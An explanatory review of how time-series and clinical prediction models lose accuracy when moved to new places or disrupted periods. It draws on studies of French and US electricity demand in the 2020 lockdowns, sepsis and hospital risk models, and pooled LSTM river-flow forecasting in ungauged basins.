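# Learned forecasters in unseen regions and disrupted periods: what degrades and what restores accuracy

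## Moving a forecaster to a new place or a changed period

Time-series forecasting means estimating future values of something that people measure repeatedly, such as electricity demand, traffic speed, river flow or weekly flu cases. A learned forecaster does this with a mathematical function, whose parameters a computer fits to minimize errors on past data. It works as long as the new data resemble the old. They may not if the forecasts are for a city or river that was not in the past data, or if people abruptly change their habits, as they did in the lockdowns of 2020.

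### A forecaster as a fitted function

Grid operators forecast electricity demand over the next 24 hours so that they can schedule power stations. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) describes the usual form of this task. Everything the operator knows at the time of forecasting goes into a list of numbers, X: recent demand, the weather forecast, the hour, the month, and whether the day is a weekend or a holiday. The forecaster is a function f that turns X into 24 numbers, one for each coming hour. Training chooses the parameters of f that minimise the average error over past pairs of inputs and outcomes, and the parameters then stay fixed. For a city-sized utility, the day-ahead error can fall below 2 percent, because demand on a mild Tuesday in March is usually similar to demand on other mild Tuesdays in March.

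Many forecasters use only past values of the series they predict. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model as a function from a "look-back" window of past values to a "horizon" of future ones. Any other input, such as temperature or a holiday flag, is a covariate. When habits change, a model that uses yesterday's demand receives some evidence of the change a day late, while a model that uses only the calendar and the weather receives none.

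### What can change

The source is the places and periods that supplied the training data, and the target is the place or period to be forecast. A spatial shift is a difference between source and target that comes from a change of place, and a temporal shift is one that comes from a later date. Berthelier and colleagues separate the two by dividing their data by place and time. They train on some sensors in an early period, then test on the same sensors later, on other sensors in the early period, and on other sensors later. The last test involves a joint shift, which a company also faces when it takes an existing model to a new city, because its training data come from the past as well as from elsewhere.

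Temporal shift can be gradual, as when road traffic grows over the years, or abrupt. Abrupt shifts can also last. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the electricity use of a building complex in central Melbourne beside pedestrian counts for the whole city. Neither fully returned to its earlier pattern when the first lockdown ended.

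In a covariate shift, the inputs take different values but the outcome still depends on them in the same way, whereas in a concept shift that dependence changes. Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025) organise their survey of the field, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, around this distinction. According to *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a replaced sensor or a change of season typically produces a covariate shift, and an outside intervention a concept shift. In *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025), "temporal shift" means only a change in the inputs over time. The term can also mean any difference between an earlier period and a later one, and this wider sense suits the lockdowns better.

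Chen and colleagues compare demand in Boston on 20 March 2019 and 20 March 2020, both weekdays with similar weather. Demand had two pronounced peaks in 2019. In 2020, five days after stay-at-home orders began, the curve was fairly flat, with one small peak in the early evening. A model that uses only weather and calendar data receives almost the same inputs on both days and returns almost the same curve, so it must be wrong on at least one of them.

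A forecaster can lose accuracy in a disrupted period even when its inputs include past demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a model that uses demand from the day before and the week before. Its typical error still rose from about 1 percent to about 5 percent in the first weeks of lockdown. On the first morning, those inputs were still at normal levels. They fell within days, but the forecasts remained inaccurate because the model had learned that demand climbs from Sunday to Monday and drops from Friday to Saturday, whereas in lockdown every day came to resemble a Saturday. When the researchers adjusted the model to lockdown data, the weight on the previous day's demand fell most for Mondays and rose notably for Saturdays.

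Changes in the inputs are sometimes easy to correct. Berthelier and colleagues trained a neural network called PatchTST to forecast 24 values of electricity use from the previous 168, and tested it on new customers at later dates. When they scaled every series by the same overall mean and spread, the mean squared error (defined below) was 23.55. When they instead scaled each window by its own mean and spread, and reversed the scaling afterwards, the error was 0.93. Most of the difficulty had come from some customers using more electricity than others. On road-traffic sensors, which were already much alike, the same step raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30. Rescaling also can't help with a concept shift, in which identical windows lead to different futures.

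The remedy therefore depends on the kind of change, as Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) argue in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. If the target has more of the cases that were rare in the source, giving those cases more weight in training may be enough. If the relationship between X and the outcome has changed, someone has to collect new outcomes or find a covariate that accounts for the change. The kind of change also depends on which covariates X contains. A lockdown changes the relationship between demand and X if X contains only weather and calendar, but it may change that relationship much less if X also includes how much people travel.

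### Levels of access to the target

How much a modeller can do about a shift depends on what data are available from the target before the forecast is due. When none are available for training, machine-learning researchers call the setting domain generalisation, which *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes as applying a model trained only on source data directly to the unseen target. Forecasters more often say "zero-shot". The term can mislead, because a zero-shot model usually still takes the target's recent values as input, though it does not update its parameters in response.

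At the next level, the modeller has the target's inputs but no outcomes. For example, a river without a gauge may have rainfall and terrain records, but nobody has measured its flow. Methods that use such inputs to make a source model fit the target belong to domain adaptation. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) calls the variant that needs no outcomes unsupervised domain adaptation.

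With a few outcomes, say two weeks of readings from a new traffic sensor, a modeller can fine-tune an existing model by continuing its training on the small new sample. This is called "few-shot" forecasting. A small sample can be enough to measure a model's error but too small to train a new model, and Cai and colleagues treat this situation as typical.

The richest level is a steady stream of outcomes. Grid operators learn yesterday's demand every morning and can correct the model with it. Nobody has to label these outcomes by hand, as they would new pictures in image recognition. But an outcome arrives only when the forecast period has passed, so a forecast four weeks ahead takes four weeks to check. A method that has such a stream will often beat a zero-shot one, but this is little evidence that it is better designed.

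### Error measures and naive baselines

Let y be the true value, ŷ the forecast and n the number of forecasts. Three averages recur:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|
- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100/n) Σ |y − ŷ| / |y|

Suppose demand is 100 and then 200 megawatts, and the forecasts are 110 and 170. The errors are 10 and 30 megawatts, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 20 megawatts, the mean squared error (MSE) is 500 and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 12.5 percent. Squaring makes the larger error count nine times as much as the smaller one, which suits a grid operator who fears one big shortfall more than many small ones. Some studies report the square root of the MSE to return to the original units. MAPE can be used to compare a large city with a small one, but it becomes very large when true values approach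 zero, such as the flow of a dry river or the traffic on a road at night. An MSE computed on rescaled data can't be meaningfully compared with results from other studies.

A transferred model's error also needs to be compared with that of simple baselines. The "last value" baseline forecasts that the next reading will equal the latest one or, for series with a weekly rhythm, the reading at the same hour a week earlier. The "recent average" baseline uses the mean of a period such as the past four weeks. Neither is trained, so neither carries over patterns from a source. If a transferred model is less accurate than these baselines, transferring it was not worthwhile. The baselines also respond to a break at different speeds. A last-value forecast reaches the new level after one reading, while a four-week average contains some pre-break days for four weeks.

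Some fields build a baseline into the score. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, common in river forecasting, compares a model with a constant forecast equal to the observed mean. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's summed squared errors to the constant forecast's, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and the constant forecast scores 0.

### Splitting the rise in error

Some places and periods are harder to forecast with any model, so when a model does worse on the target than on the source, part of the difference may have nothing to do with the move.

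Write f_S for the model that learned from the source and f_T for a comparable model that learned from ample target data. Let E_S and E_T be the errors on the source and on the target. The observed rise is E_T(f_S) − E_S(f_S). Subtracting and adding E_T(f_T) leaves it unchanged and splits it in two:

E_T(f_S) − E_S(f_S) = [E_T(f_S) − E_T(f_T)] + [E_T(f_T) − E_S(f_S)]

The first bracket is the transfer gap, the accuracy lost by training in a different place or period from the target. The second is the change in difficulty, or how much worse a model trained on the target does there than a model trained on the source does on the source.

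Suppose a model has an error of 10 on its source and 18 on the target, where a locally trained model has an error of 15. The increase of 8 consists of a transfer gap of 3 and a change in difficulty of 5. If adaptation reduces the transferred model's error to 16, it closes two thirds of the transfer gap.

If a study omits the local model and reports only 10, 18 and 16, readers cannot tell how much of the loss was recoverable. Adaptation recovered a quarter of the loss relative to the baseline of 10, but the recoverable amount depends on what a local model would have scored. If it would have scored 11, the gap was 7 and adaptation closed less than a third of it. If it would have scored 16, adaptation closed the whole gap.

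The first bracket corresponds to the "transfer loss" that Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) defined in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*. They trained classifiers on reviews of one type of product and tested them on another. The transfer loss was the resulting error minus the error of a baseline model trained on data from the tested type. They also divided the first error by the second (18/15, or 1.2, in the invented example), because a few very hard targets can dominate an average of differences.

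The transfer gap can vary widely in real data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes the task of finding heads of wheat in photographs. Accuracy on fields in new regions was 49.6 percent, and 63.3 percent when the training set included some pictures from those regions. Both figures come from the same target fields, so the 13.7-point difference estimates the transfer gap with the difficulty of the fields held constant. *WILDS* also examines predictions of whether a pedestrian whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between locations and racial groups, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help, so the transfer gap was close to zero. The researchers suspect that noisier records, possibly a product of biased policing, explain the differences in accuracy.

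In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested PatchTST's influenza forecasts on later dates in familiar US regions and, separately, on regions absent from training. One week ahead, the MSE was 0.129 in the familiar regions and 0.165 in the new ones. Four weeks ahead, it was 0.722 in the familiar regions and 0.709 in the new ones. Being unfamiliar with a region is unlikely to improve a forecast, so the two test sets probably differ in difficulty. If they do, the one-week difference is not a clean measure of transfer either.

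The places that most need a transferred model have too little data to train a local one as a reference. *WILDS* has no purely local model for any of its ten datasets. For four of them, it uses a reference trained on a mixture of source and target data, which can understate what a local model would achieve. For the other six, it compares scores on different test data. For the first week of a lockdown, a proper reference can be trained only afterwards. Even when a local model is available, a model trained on data from the target and fifty other places may have a lower error than the local model's E_T(f_T), which makes the gap negative. Cai and colleagues instead divide the loss of accuracy into parts due to harder but familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs, and changes in how outcomes depend on inputs. Their method requires some target outcomes but no local model. It helps in choosing a remedy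 but doesn't show how low the error could go.

### Five remedies and three disagreements

Researchers have put forward five main ways to close the gap:

- Pooled training fits one model, with all or nearly all parameters shared, to data from many places, so that a new place is less likely to be unlike all of them.
- Adaptation adjusts a source model to one particular target, through fine-tuning or domain adaptation.
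- Daily updating corrects the model each time a new outcome arrives.
- Behavioural data, such as counts of trips from mobile phones, give the model a covariate that moves when habits do.
- Large-scale pretraining fits a model to a vast and mixed collection of series before anyone applies it to the target, with or without fine-tuning.

Advocates of these methods disagree on three points. The first is whether tailoring a model to each target works better than pooling the data. Chen and colleagues hold that a single pooled model averages away the differences between regions, and they prefer a form of multi-task learning in which regions share the early layers of a neural network but keep separate final ones. The second concerns location embeddings, vectors of numbers that a model learns for each sensor or district to represent its usual patterns. These may improve forecasts one year but be out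 of date the next if the place has changed. The third is whether any method works in the first days of a shock, before the target has produced outcomes to learn from. Obst and colleagues tried to address this for France by using the change in demand in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier.

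## How much accuracy forecasters have lost

Researchers favour different remedies, but they agree that forecasters lost accuracy during the lockdowns and often lose it in new places. Some of the clearest measurements come from electricity grids and hospitals, where the losses had different causes. Most of the measured loss in French electricity forecasting was a transfer gap, while much of the loss in hospitals came from a target that was harder to predict or from changes in how researchers measured accuracy.

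### Electricity demand in spring 2020

Électricité de France, the main French electricity supplier, forecasts demand with generalised additive models, which add up separate smooth curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs. Obst and colleagues at the company trained such a model on national demand from January 2012 to August 2019, then kept its parameters fixed. Its MAPE was 1.39 percent from September 2019 to 15 March 2020, 4.83 percent in the first month of lockdown, and 3.12 percent from mid-April to 7 June. None of the rise came from errors in weather forecasts, because the researchers used observed temperatures instead.

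The additive model's errors stayed large well beyond the first morning. Its root mean squared error was 1,085 megawatts before lockdown, 3,005 over the first two days and 2,961 over the whole first month. ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its own recent values, had a MAPE of 4.10 percent before lockdown, about three times that of the additive model. In the first month ARIMA's MAPE was 5.44 percent, and the additive model had lost most of its advantage.

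The transfer gap cannot be measured directly, because there was not enough lockdown data in March 2020 to train a French model on. But the researchers also tested a version that corrected itself as new outcomes arrived, and its error can stand in for that of a model trained on ample lockdown data. In the first month that error was 2.73 percent. By this estimate, the transfer gap accounts for 2.10 points of the 3.44-point rise in the original model's error, and a change in difficulty accounts for the other 1.34. From mid-April the self-correcting version's error was 1.62 percent, close to the normal 1.39 percent. The original model's error was still 1.73 points above normal, and the transfer gap accounts for 1.50 of those points. The first month's estimate of 2.10 is probably too low, because the self-correcting version started with no lockdown data and its early mistakes count towards its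 average error.

The accuracy of grid operators' own published forecasts also changed, though less uniformly. Chen and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts for randomly selected days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's operator forecast 1.28 percent too much demand in 2019 and 5.39 percent too much in 2020. In Germany, forecasts were 3.51 percent too low in 2019 and 2.49 percent too high in 2020. The researchers describe the errors as significantly larger in 2020, but the average German error was smaller that year.

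Measured as a shift towards over-forecasting, the change was larger in Germany (6.0 percentage points) than in California (4.1). If German forecasts were usually too low before the pandemic, that bias would have hidden part of the break. These averages can also hide large errors, since a forecast that is too high in the morning and too low in the evening may have an average error near zero. By April 2020, staff had also already adjusted the forecasts by hand. Because the figures cover only a selection of days and include no reference model, they can't be used to distinguish a transfer gap from a target that was harder to predict.

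*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (Ruan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of how much the adjustments helped. It uses a neural network to estimate what daily peak demand in seven US electricity markets would have been without the pandemic. Actual peaks were on average 8.07 percent below the estimate in April 2020, 7.88 percent below it in May and 2.96 percent below it in June. California's peaks were 9.28 percent below the estimate in April, so a forecaster with no information about the pandemic would have overestimated them by about 10 percent, roughly twice the operator's published error. The two error figures cover different hours and days, but they suggest that recent demand data and manual corrections had already removed part of the error. The estimates are also uncertain. In Texas, the 80 percent range for the April reduction ran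 from almost zero to 8.8 percent.

### Why the forecasts were too high

In Boston, peak and average demand both fell by more than 25 percent between mid-February and mid-April 2020. Chen and colleagues found that this drop correlated only weakly with the rising temperature, so a model could have predicted little of it from the weather and none of it from the calendar.

Past demand was a better predictor, but French demand kept falling through the first weeks of lockdown, so the previous week's figure was repeatedly too high.

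Obst and colleagues tested treating every day as a Saturday, with no other change to the model, because weekday demand now followed a Saturday's pattern. The MAPE in the first month was 6.09 percent, worse than the unchanged model's 4.83 percent. The forecasts were too low because the change matched the shape of daily demand but not its level.

### A break in electricity prices

Electricity prices offer another measure of the break, though this evidence concerns the prices being forecast rather than forecast errors. Ruan and colleagues scored each price in Chicago by its position in a reference distribution. Their index is |1 − 2F(x)|, where F(x) is the share of reference prices at or below x. It equals 0 for a median price and approaches 1 for very high or very low prices. They counted a price as extreme when its index exceeded 0.9544, which means it fell in the outermost 4.6 percent of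 the distribution.

About eight extreme hourly prices would be normal in a 168-hour week. From March to June 2019 the average was 6.65 a week. In the same months of 2020 it was 34.71, about a fifth of all hours, and many of these prices were unusually low. A model trained on the earlier prices would have had few examples of such hours to learn from.

A collapse in natural gas prices at about the same time as the pandemic also contributed, because gas often determines the price of electricity. When the researchers included gas prices in a regression, the pandemic was still statistically significantly associated with abnormal prices. They also found that the effects of gas and the pandemic depended on each other, so it is hard to separate their contributions to the break.

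### Ranking and calibration in hospitals

Hospital models usually predict whether an event will happen, such as a death within 90 days, and give each patient a risk score. They can be wrong in two ways that a single error figure would not distinguish.

One way a forecaster can lose accuracy is by ranking patients badly. Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

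The other is poor calibration, which means the predicted risks are too high or too low. For example, a model might predict a 20 percent risk for a group of patients when only 10 percent have the event. The model may still rank the patients perfectly, because doubling every patient's risk doesn't change their order.

Hospitals often act on a fixed cut-off, so the positive predictive value also matters. This is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and it depends heavily on how common the event is. Suppose a model flags half of the patients who will fall ill and a tenth of those who won't. If 10 in 100 patients fall ill, about 36 percent of the flags are correct. If only 5 in 100 do, about 21 percent are correct, though the model separates the two groups equally well in both cases.

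### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7 percent of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. They also judged its calibration poor.

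Epic and the University of Michigan team measured different things, so the gap between their results does not directly show how much accuracy the tool lost by moving to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

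Such choices can change the result substantially. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model, trained on local data, on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending only on which of three common definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, keeping only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a common early step when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUROC to 0.75.

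The unit of analysis affects AUROC just as much. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 when researchers scored each hospital stay once, and 0.62 when they scored every prediction. Epic's figures and Michigan's differ by 0.13 to 0.20, and differences in definitions, timing and units can produce a gap that large. The 2021 study is good evidence that the model worked poorly at Michigan, but it doesn't show how much better the model had worked in the hospitals where Epic developed it.

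A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The first version of the model had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the health system. The second version, which each system had tuned on its own past patients, did better at all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

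This improvement may come partly from a change of model rather than from closing a transfer gap. The second version uses a collection of decision trees instead of a logistic regression, and nobody tested it without local tuning, so the study can't show how much the tuning contributed.

All four systems had tuned the second version locally, so most of the remaining difference between 0.82 and 0.92 probably reflects how hard their patients were to predict. The model did worst at the two specialist referral centres, where fewer than half of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60 to 72 percent at the other two systems. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay tends to be harder to predict.

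Even after local tuning, scores were still not comparable across hospitals. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts, even if the model ranked its patients well.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of definitions by predicting deaths in seven Toronto hospitals with similar records. When they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over. For younger patients it rose by 0.07, but a measure more sensitive to false alarms fell by 0.26. The researchers detected no shift when they moved models from academic to community hospitals, and they interpret the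 shift as one-way. However, a one-way loss could also occur if outcomes are harder to predict for patients in academic hospitals, so it is weak evidence of a transfer gap.

### Hospital models in the pandemic

Epic's first sepsis model produced many more alerts when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell by 35 percent, yet daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

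The researchers did not check whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a model that worked properly would be expected to issue some additional alerts. The study shows that the burden on staff increased, but not that the model became less accurate.

The largest recent study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), measured the accuracy of a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. It used 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. The model dated from 2016, and the main analysis covered the 10 percent of patients with the highest scores each year. Positive predictive value in this group fell from 18.3 percent for patients scored in December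 2016 to 14.3 percent for those scored in December 2020, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. The AUROC remained stable, but calibration worsened, and the predicted risks were inaccurate for the patients at highest risk.

Positive predictive value fell mainly because admissions and deaths became rarer, dropping from 3.8 to 3.0 percent of patients. When fewer patients have an event, the tenth ranked at highest risk includes more false positives, even if the model ranks patients equally well. The published counts show that this top tenth contained 48.4 percent of the patients who were admitted or died in the first year and 47.8 percent in the last. If that share had stayed the same, the positive predictive value would still have fallen to about 14.4 percent.

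Almost the whole decline therefore came from the task becoming harder, unlike the loss in French electricity forecasting. A new model would have had to place about 62 percent of the events in the top tenth to restore the original 18.3 percent, and the old model never placed much more than 50 percent there. Kolla and colleagues also retrained the model without the inputs that had changed or that most influenced the score, but this did not reduce the decline. Retraining might still have improved calibration, which a comparison of rankings doesn't measure.

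Smaller studies found a similar pattern. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* reapplied a COVID-19 model to 2,892 later admissions at the same six hospitals. Most measures declined modestly, but positive predictive value fell more, probably because fewer patients died or needed ventilators. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined predictions of death after surgery at a single hospital. The AUROC of its main models hardly changed, but the trade-off between predicting deaths and avoiding false alarms became much worse.

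A fixed threshold can perform worse over time even when a model still ranks cases accurately. *Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model* describes a model of hospital admission and death among people infected with COVID-19, whose AUROC was fairly steady over time. The researchers set a threshold meant to flag 10 percent of infections, but in the final year it flagged far fewer. The share of severe cases above the threshold varied from under 30 to over 50 percent. Up to mid-2021, 15 to 22 percent of flagged infections led to admission or death, compared with fewer than 7 percent in the last six months.

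One reported loss is much larger than the others and hard to believe. Subasri and colleagues state that updating their Toronto model during the pandemic raised its AUROC by 0.44 over leaving it unchanged. Since the maximum is 1, the unchanged model can't have scored above 0.56, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet they found no overall shift for the pandemic period, only one in April 2020. The figure needs an explanation before anyone uses it to estimate how much accuracy an outdated model loses.

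### Slow drift and abrupt breaks

Gradual change reduced accuracy much less in these studies. The French additive model was still accurate six months after its training data ended, but its error then more than tripled within weeks. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline in any measure between 2016 and 2018.

However, they do not cleanly separate slow drift from the effects of the pandemic. They treat 2016 to 2018 as the gradual period and 2019 to 2020 as the abrupt one. By the published counts, the largest fall in positive predictive value came between those periods, from 18.4 percent for patients scored in December 2018 to 15.7 percent for those scored in December 2019. The 90 days following the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so the pandemic can have affected only the last few weeks. Something else probably contributed to the fall, and neither comparison captures it.

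Inputs can also drift for years. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compares visits to an emergency department between 2018 and 2023 with a 2016–2017 reference. The mix of patients' complaints differed strongly from the reference in all but one quarter, and patients' average age rose by 1.7 years. A classifier could distinguish the newer visits from the older ones with an AUROC of 0.70, but none of these measurements establishes that predictions became worse.

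Some models remain accurate through considerable change. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, monitored a model that predicts the results of blood cultures, which are tests for bacteria in the blood. Its training data contained no COVID-19 patients, but 328 appeared in the year to September 2022, while the hospital kept revising its pandemic rules. The AUROC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 found in earlier tests, and calibration remained good. But monitoring began in October 2021, so it missed the first months of the pandemic, when a drop in performance would have been most likely to appear.

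## The case for training one model on many places

Only a few percent of the world's watersheds have a gauge that measures flow, so on most rivers nobody can check a transferred model against local outcomes, as hospitals and grid operators eventually can. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) also found that richer countries tend to have longer flow records, so data are often scarcest where people are most vulnerable to floods. Without local measurements, a modeller cannot fine-tune a model to a river or correct it each morning. The forecast has to rely on what the river has in common with others, and the evidence for pooled training is strongest for such rivers.

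Hydrologists traditionally fit a separate model to each river. The model tracks water through a few stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater, and hydrologists adjust its parameters until the simulated flow matches the local record. *Towards learning universal, regional, and local hydrological behaviors via machine learning* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) addresses a long-standing problem with these models, which become much less accurate when fitted to many basins together. Neural networks became more accurate when trained on many basins together.

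### How one rule can fit different catchments

Most of this work uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Each day it receives the weather over a catchment, the area of land that drains to one point on a river, along with fixed descriptors of that catchment. *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 typical descriptors, including area, slope, forest cover, soil depth, the proportions of sand and clay, and the share of precipitation that falls as snow.

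The network turns these inputs into a flow estimate in three steps:

1. It updates its memory, a list of numbers c. "Gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1, determine how much of yesterday's memory to keep and how much of today's input to add.
2. It computes an output h = o × tanh(c), where the output gate o depends on today's inputs and yesterday's output. Every number in h lies between −1 and 1.
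3. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and adds a constant. The result is the day's flow.

All catchments share the same trained parameters for the gates and the weighted sum. But the gates also depend on the descriptors, so the same rain can produce different flows in different places. In a high, cold catchment, the network can learn to hold winter precipitation in memory until the weather warms, as a snowpack would. In a steep catchment with thin soil, it can learn to release most of the rain within a day.

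A single network can preserve regional differences if it is given descriptors of each catchment. According to *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine Learning*, it can use the same parts for catchments that behave alike and separate parts for those that don't. Chen and colleagues' objection to pooling, that a single model averages away regional differences, still applies to any difference the descriptors leave out.

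Forecasting flow in an unmeasured catchment then requires only the catchment's descriptors and its weather, usually for the preceding year. The model keeps the same parameters and never uses flow measurements from that catchment, so the forecast is strictly zero-shot.

### Unmeasured basins in the United States

*Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 531 US basins with about 30 years of daily data. The basins ranged from 4 to 2,000 square kilometres and from very wet to very dry. The researchers divided them into groups, trained a network on all groups but one, and predicted flow in the remaining group. They repeated this until every basin had predictions from a network that had never been trained on that basin's flow data.

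They scored the predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), on which a perfect forecast scores 1 and a constant forecast of the average flow scores 0. An NSE of 0.69 means that the squared errors total 31 percent of the constant forecast's. The constant forecast is easy to beat on a river with a regular spring flood, so an NSE is more informative when compared with another model's NSE on the same rivers.

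The LSTM, which had no local flow data, reached a median NSE of 0.69. The median was 0.64 for the Sacramento model, a conventional model that the researchers had calibrated to each basin with 15 years of local flow data, and 0.58 for the US government's National Water Model. By these medians, the LSTM's squared error was about 14 percent smaller than the Sacramento model's.

The LSTM differs from the Sacramento model in both design and training data, and its advantage could come from either. This hardly matters for choosing between the two models, but it means the comparison doesn't measure the transfer gap or show how much accuracy a gauge would add.

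### Gauged rivers also benefit

In their 2024 paper, Kratzert and colleagues argue that pooling data from many rivers improves forecasts even for rivers with long records. They sampled 150 recent papers that used LSTMs to predict river flow and found that 122 trained models on individual catchments, which they consider a mistake.

To show why, they trained networks on all 531 US basins together and, separately, on each basin alone, with about ten years of data per basin and settings tuned to each river for the single-basin networks. When both kinds were tested on the same rivers in other years, the pooled networks were more accurate overall. Two conventional models, by contrast, did better when hydrologists had calibrated them locally. The LSTM's median NSE also kept rising as the training set grew, up to the full 531 basins. A purely local LSTM is therefore a weak reference, and the transfer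 gap measured against it could easily be negative.

One reason to train on many rivers is that it probably lets a network predict larger floods. Because every number in h lies between −1 and 1, a network's predictions have a ceiling equal to its constant plus the sum of the absolute values of its final weights. A network trained on one river only needs weights large enough for the floods in that river's record. In the test years, more than 6,000 daily flows exceeded the ceilings of the single-basin networks for their own rivers, while only 10 exceeded the pooled network's ceiling. Greater variety in the training data probably explains much of this difference, but the pooled network was also larger, with 256 memory cells compared with at most 32 in each single-basin network.

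Kratzert and colleagues found that training on all 531 basins together produced better networks than training only on similar basins, which they grouped into 18 geographical regions or into six clusters with similar descriptors. These groups still produced better networks than random groups of the same size. With several thousand basins, a large group of similar rivers might produce better networks than the full collection.

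In some basins, a network trained on a smaller group was significantly better than the pooled network, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which basins these would be. They expect fine-tuning to increase the advantage of pooled networks, but they did not test this.

### Floods worldwide

Nearing and colleagues, most of them at Google, extended the approach to 5,680 gauges around the world. They divided the gauges at random into ten groups and predicted each group with a network trained on the other nine. They also excluded the test years from the training data. They compared the results with those of GloFAS, the global flood forecasting system of the European Union's Copernicus programme. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2024.

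They defined floods by return period. A five-year flood is one that a river reaches or exceeds once every five years on average. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted floods that happened with the share of actual floods that the model predicted. The network scored higher than GloFAS at 70 percent of gauges for two-year floods and at 49 percent for ten-year floods, with many ties. For floods with return periods of up to five years, its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. GloFAS had an advantage in the comparison because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test gauges and years.

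A second comparison, closer to the American one, used the 1,144 gauges where GloFAS had local calibration and the network still had none. The network matched GloFAS on the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines timing, variability and average bias and is the score GloFAS's developers had used for calibration. It did better than GloFAS on the NSE.

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, accept that the network beats GloFAS but dispute that it is reliable enough for flood warnings. Nearing and colleagues had counted a flood as predicted if the simulated and observed flows crossed their thresholds within two days of each other. They had also set the simulated flow's threshold from the simulation itself, so a model that always predicted half the true flow could still score well. Li and colleagues rescored the estimates for the current day using thresholds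 from observed flow, and required both flows to cross on the same day. The network then detected fewer than 6 percent of ten-year floods, and only 7 percent of the ten-year floods it predicted were real.

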